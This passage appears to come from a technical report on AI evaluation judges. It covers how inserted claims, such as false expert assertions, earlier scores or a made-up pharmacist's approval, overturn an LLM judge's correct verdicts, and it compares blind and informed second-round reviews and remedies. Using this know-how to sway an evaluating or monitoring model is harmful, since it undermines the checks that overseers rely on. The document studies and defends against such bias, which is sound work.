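The wording of the claim mattered a lot. In a separate test with Sonnet, asserting that a fault was present had much more effect than asking the judge to check for it. Claims from an expert had more effect than claims from another LLM judge, and "definitely" had more effect than "might". Even an offhand remark from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the work overturned about one correct verdict in ten.

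The claim had about half as much effect in the middle of the record as in the judge's instructions or in a final message. If this also holds for chats, a user's message saying "my pharmacist says your advice is fine" will mislead the judge less than a similar note that the team adds to the judge's prompt. More generally, people and other models can argue judges out of correct verdicts.

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet:

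| Remedy | Correct verdicts that a false claim overturned | Wrong verdicts that a true claim corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Warn the judge that earlier reviews may be unreliable | 5% | 12% |
| Require evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Add detailed advice drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Review each failing verdict and overturn it if it cites no specific fault | 16% | 29% |

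The last column matters because the added claim always contradicted the judge, so it was true whenever the judge had been wrong. Sonnet followed true claims more often than false ones, so an outside opinion can raise its accuracy if the opinion is right often enough.

The table gives a rough idea of how often that is. If a reviewer and the judge disagree on 100 items and the reviewer is right on 20, showing the judge the reviewer's conclusion would correct about 6 wrong verdicts and overturn about 14 correct ones. Adding the warning would reduce these to about 2 and 4. If the reviewer is right on 50, showing the conclusion without the warning would correct 15 and overturn 9. The corrected and overturned verdicts would be equal in number if the reviewer were right on 37.5 of the 100 items without the warning, or about 29 with it.

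A reviewer who is as accurate as the judge would be right on half of their disagreements, so the reviewer's notes would help on average. But the team could do better by keeping the two verdicts separate and sending all 100 disagreements to a person. If the judge is shown the reviewer's conclusion first, it will adopt that conclusion in some of those cases, and the team won't know there was a disagreement.

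### Second rounds with and without the first verdict

A second round can also show or hide the first verdict. Two recent benchmarks differed in how much they revealed in the second round.

*LinAlg-Bench* (Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to classify 1,156 wrong answers to matrix problems by their first mistake, such as a reversed sign. A second call to the same model received the original answer, the proposed category and a question to test that category, but not the first call's reasoning. For a reversed sign, the question was whether the wrong number had the same absolute value as the right one.

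The second call agreed with the first on 82% to 83% of the answers, depending on the size of the matrix. The whole process matched 92.6% of 593 labels the researchers assigned by hand. The second call was only partly blind, because it included the proposed category, and a label alone was enough to bias GPT-4.1 in the test with marketing messages. The 92.6% also reflects improvements people made to the prompts after reviewing disagreements, so it doesn't show how much the second call contributed.

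*DecisionTraceBench* (Du, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems can track decisions in financial conversations. One model, Astra, judged whether a system's wording meant the same as the reference answer. A second model, Kimi-K3, then reviewed 2,366 of these judgments with access to everything, including Astra's verdict and reason. Kimi could contradict a verdict only if it identified a specific error, the rule that applied and the evidence.

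Kimi contradicted 154 of Astra's verdicts and settled 103 of the 104 cases that Astra had left open. In 129 of the 154, Astra had rejected wording that Kimi judged equivalent. A person decided the cases on which the two models disagreed. Accepting all of Kimi's proposals instead would have changed no score by more than 1.81 percentage points.

Kimi therefore objected to about 7% of Astra's definite verdicts, while the second call in *LinAlg-Bench* disagreed with the first on 17% to 18%. This comparison doesn't show that blinding caused the gap, because the tasks differed and Kimi had to meet a high standard before objecting. The low rate could mean that Astra was usually right or that Kimi was biased toward accepting its verdicts, and the design can't separate these explanations. Du and colleagues say that their procedure doesn't measure independent agreement. In a later review of 1,471 decisions,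 grouped into 48 batches, Kimi raised only eight objections.

In their March 2026 study, Biskupski and Kleber also showed the second judge everything from the first round, including the original task, the first output and its explanation. The second judge was the same model, and they told it to correct any errors. This self-review made nearly every combination of model and prompt worse. It added no new context, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if the second round also included the full dialogue.

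The closest comparison of the two approaches comes from the 222 marketing messages that the company's classifier had labelled wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these errors when it judged the messages without seeing the classifier's label, nearly twice the 25 it corrected when it saw the label.

That doesn't show that hiding the verdict gives better results overall. Without seeing any labels, GPT-4.1 misjudged 52 of the 219 messages the classifier had labelled correctly, and it got 215 of all 441 messages right, slightly fewer than the classifier's 219. Showing GPT-4.1 the classifier's correct labels might have prevented many of those 52 errors, but Kapetanovic and colleagues tested only wrong labels on these messages. The stronger argument for a blind second round is that it leaves disagreements visible for a person to review, though it won't reveal errors that both judges make.

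### How to build the second round

The evidence supports starting a new conversation for every item and every round. The judge should see the rubric and the full dialogue, but no verdicts on other items. This costs more than putting many items in one conversation. If a team can't afford it, Temkit recommends mixing items that will probably pass with items that will probably fail, and using separate conversations only for the doubtful ones.

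The second prompt should also leave out the first verdict, its confidence score and any sign that the item has failed an earlier check. One simple way to do this is to reuse the prompt for items that receive the full dialogue from the start.

The first judge's request for context, such as "which product the user asked about", can help the second judge find the right message in a long dialogue. But a request that makes a claim, such as "this reply may be about a prescription drug", could bias the second judge. Asking a judge to check something had much less effect than asserting it, so the program should pass on the request as a neutral question or leave it out.

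Whenever the judge sees a full dialogue, the prompt should mark the reply to be judged. This rule rests mainly on common sense and on Zheng and colleagues' experience with two-turn questions. None of the experiments on context bias tested it.

The judge should also quote the passage that decides the label, so that a person can see whether it relied on the right message. But quoting won't stop the judge from deferring to someone else's opinion. In the study by Brown and colleagues, requiring evidence reduced the harm from false claims only from 18% to 16%. The judge in the database example had the right evidence when it gave the wrong verdict.

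Removing a user's claims from the dialogue risks losing facts that matter, unlike removing the team's own scores and notes from the prompt. "My doctor told me to take four a day" may be relevant to whether a dose is safe, while "my doctor says your answers are excellent" isn't. A short warning to the judge that opinions about the reply may be wrong seems worthwhile. The team should test it on true claims as well as false ones, since the warning that worked best also prevented more than half of the helpful corrections.

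A team could measure context bias on its own dialogues by having the judge score several versions of each one, all ending with the same reply. In the iron tablets example, that reply is "Yes, you can take two of the iron tablets". One version would keep the original wording, and the other three would each add one thing: praise from the user, an earlier score, or a false claim that a pharmacist had approved the reply. The team would then count verdict changes separately in each direction, and changes beyond the judge's ordinary noise would show the bias.

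The test needs one more version, in which the user hasn't taken any tablets that day and two would be safe. The verdict should change in this version, but a judge that ignored the rest of the dialogue would not change it.

### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies compares, on the same labelled dialogues, judges given only an excerpt, judges given the full dialogue from the start, and judges given an excerpt and then the full dialogue if they need it. The studies show that irrelevant material can change verdicts, but not whether it causes more errors in real dialogues than seeing the decisive message prevents.

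A direct test would use dialogues that people have read in full and labelled. The proportion with a decisive message outside the excerpt should be about what the team expects in practice. The same judge would label every dialogue in all three ways, with the same rubric and reasoning settings.

Two more tests would help to explain the results. One would use the second-round prompt without the added dialogue, and the other would use the same prompt with both the dialogue and the first verdict.

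The number of dialogues needed for the test depends on the smallest difference in accuracy worth detecting. Suppose two of the arrangements differ on 10% of dialogues, with one right and the other wrong. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points, at the usual 5% significance level, would then require about 870 dialogues. A difference of 1 point, the gap between full dialogue and the weaker two-round system in the invented example of 1,000 items, would require about 7,800.
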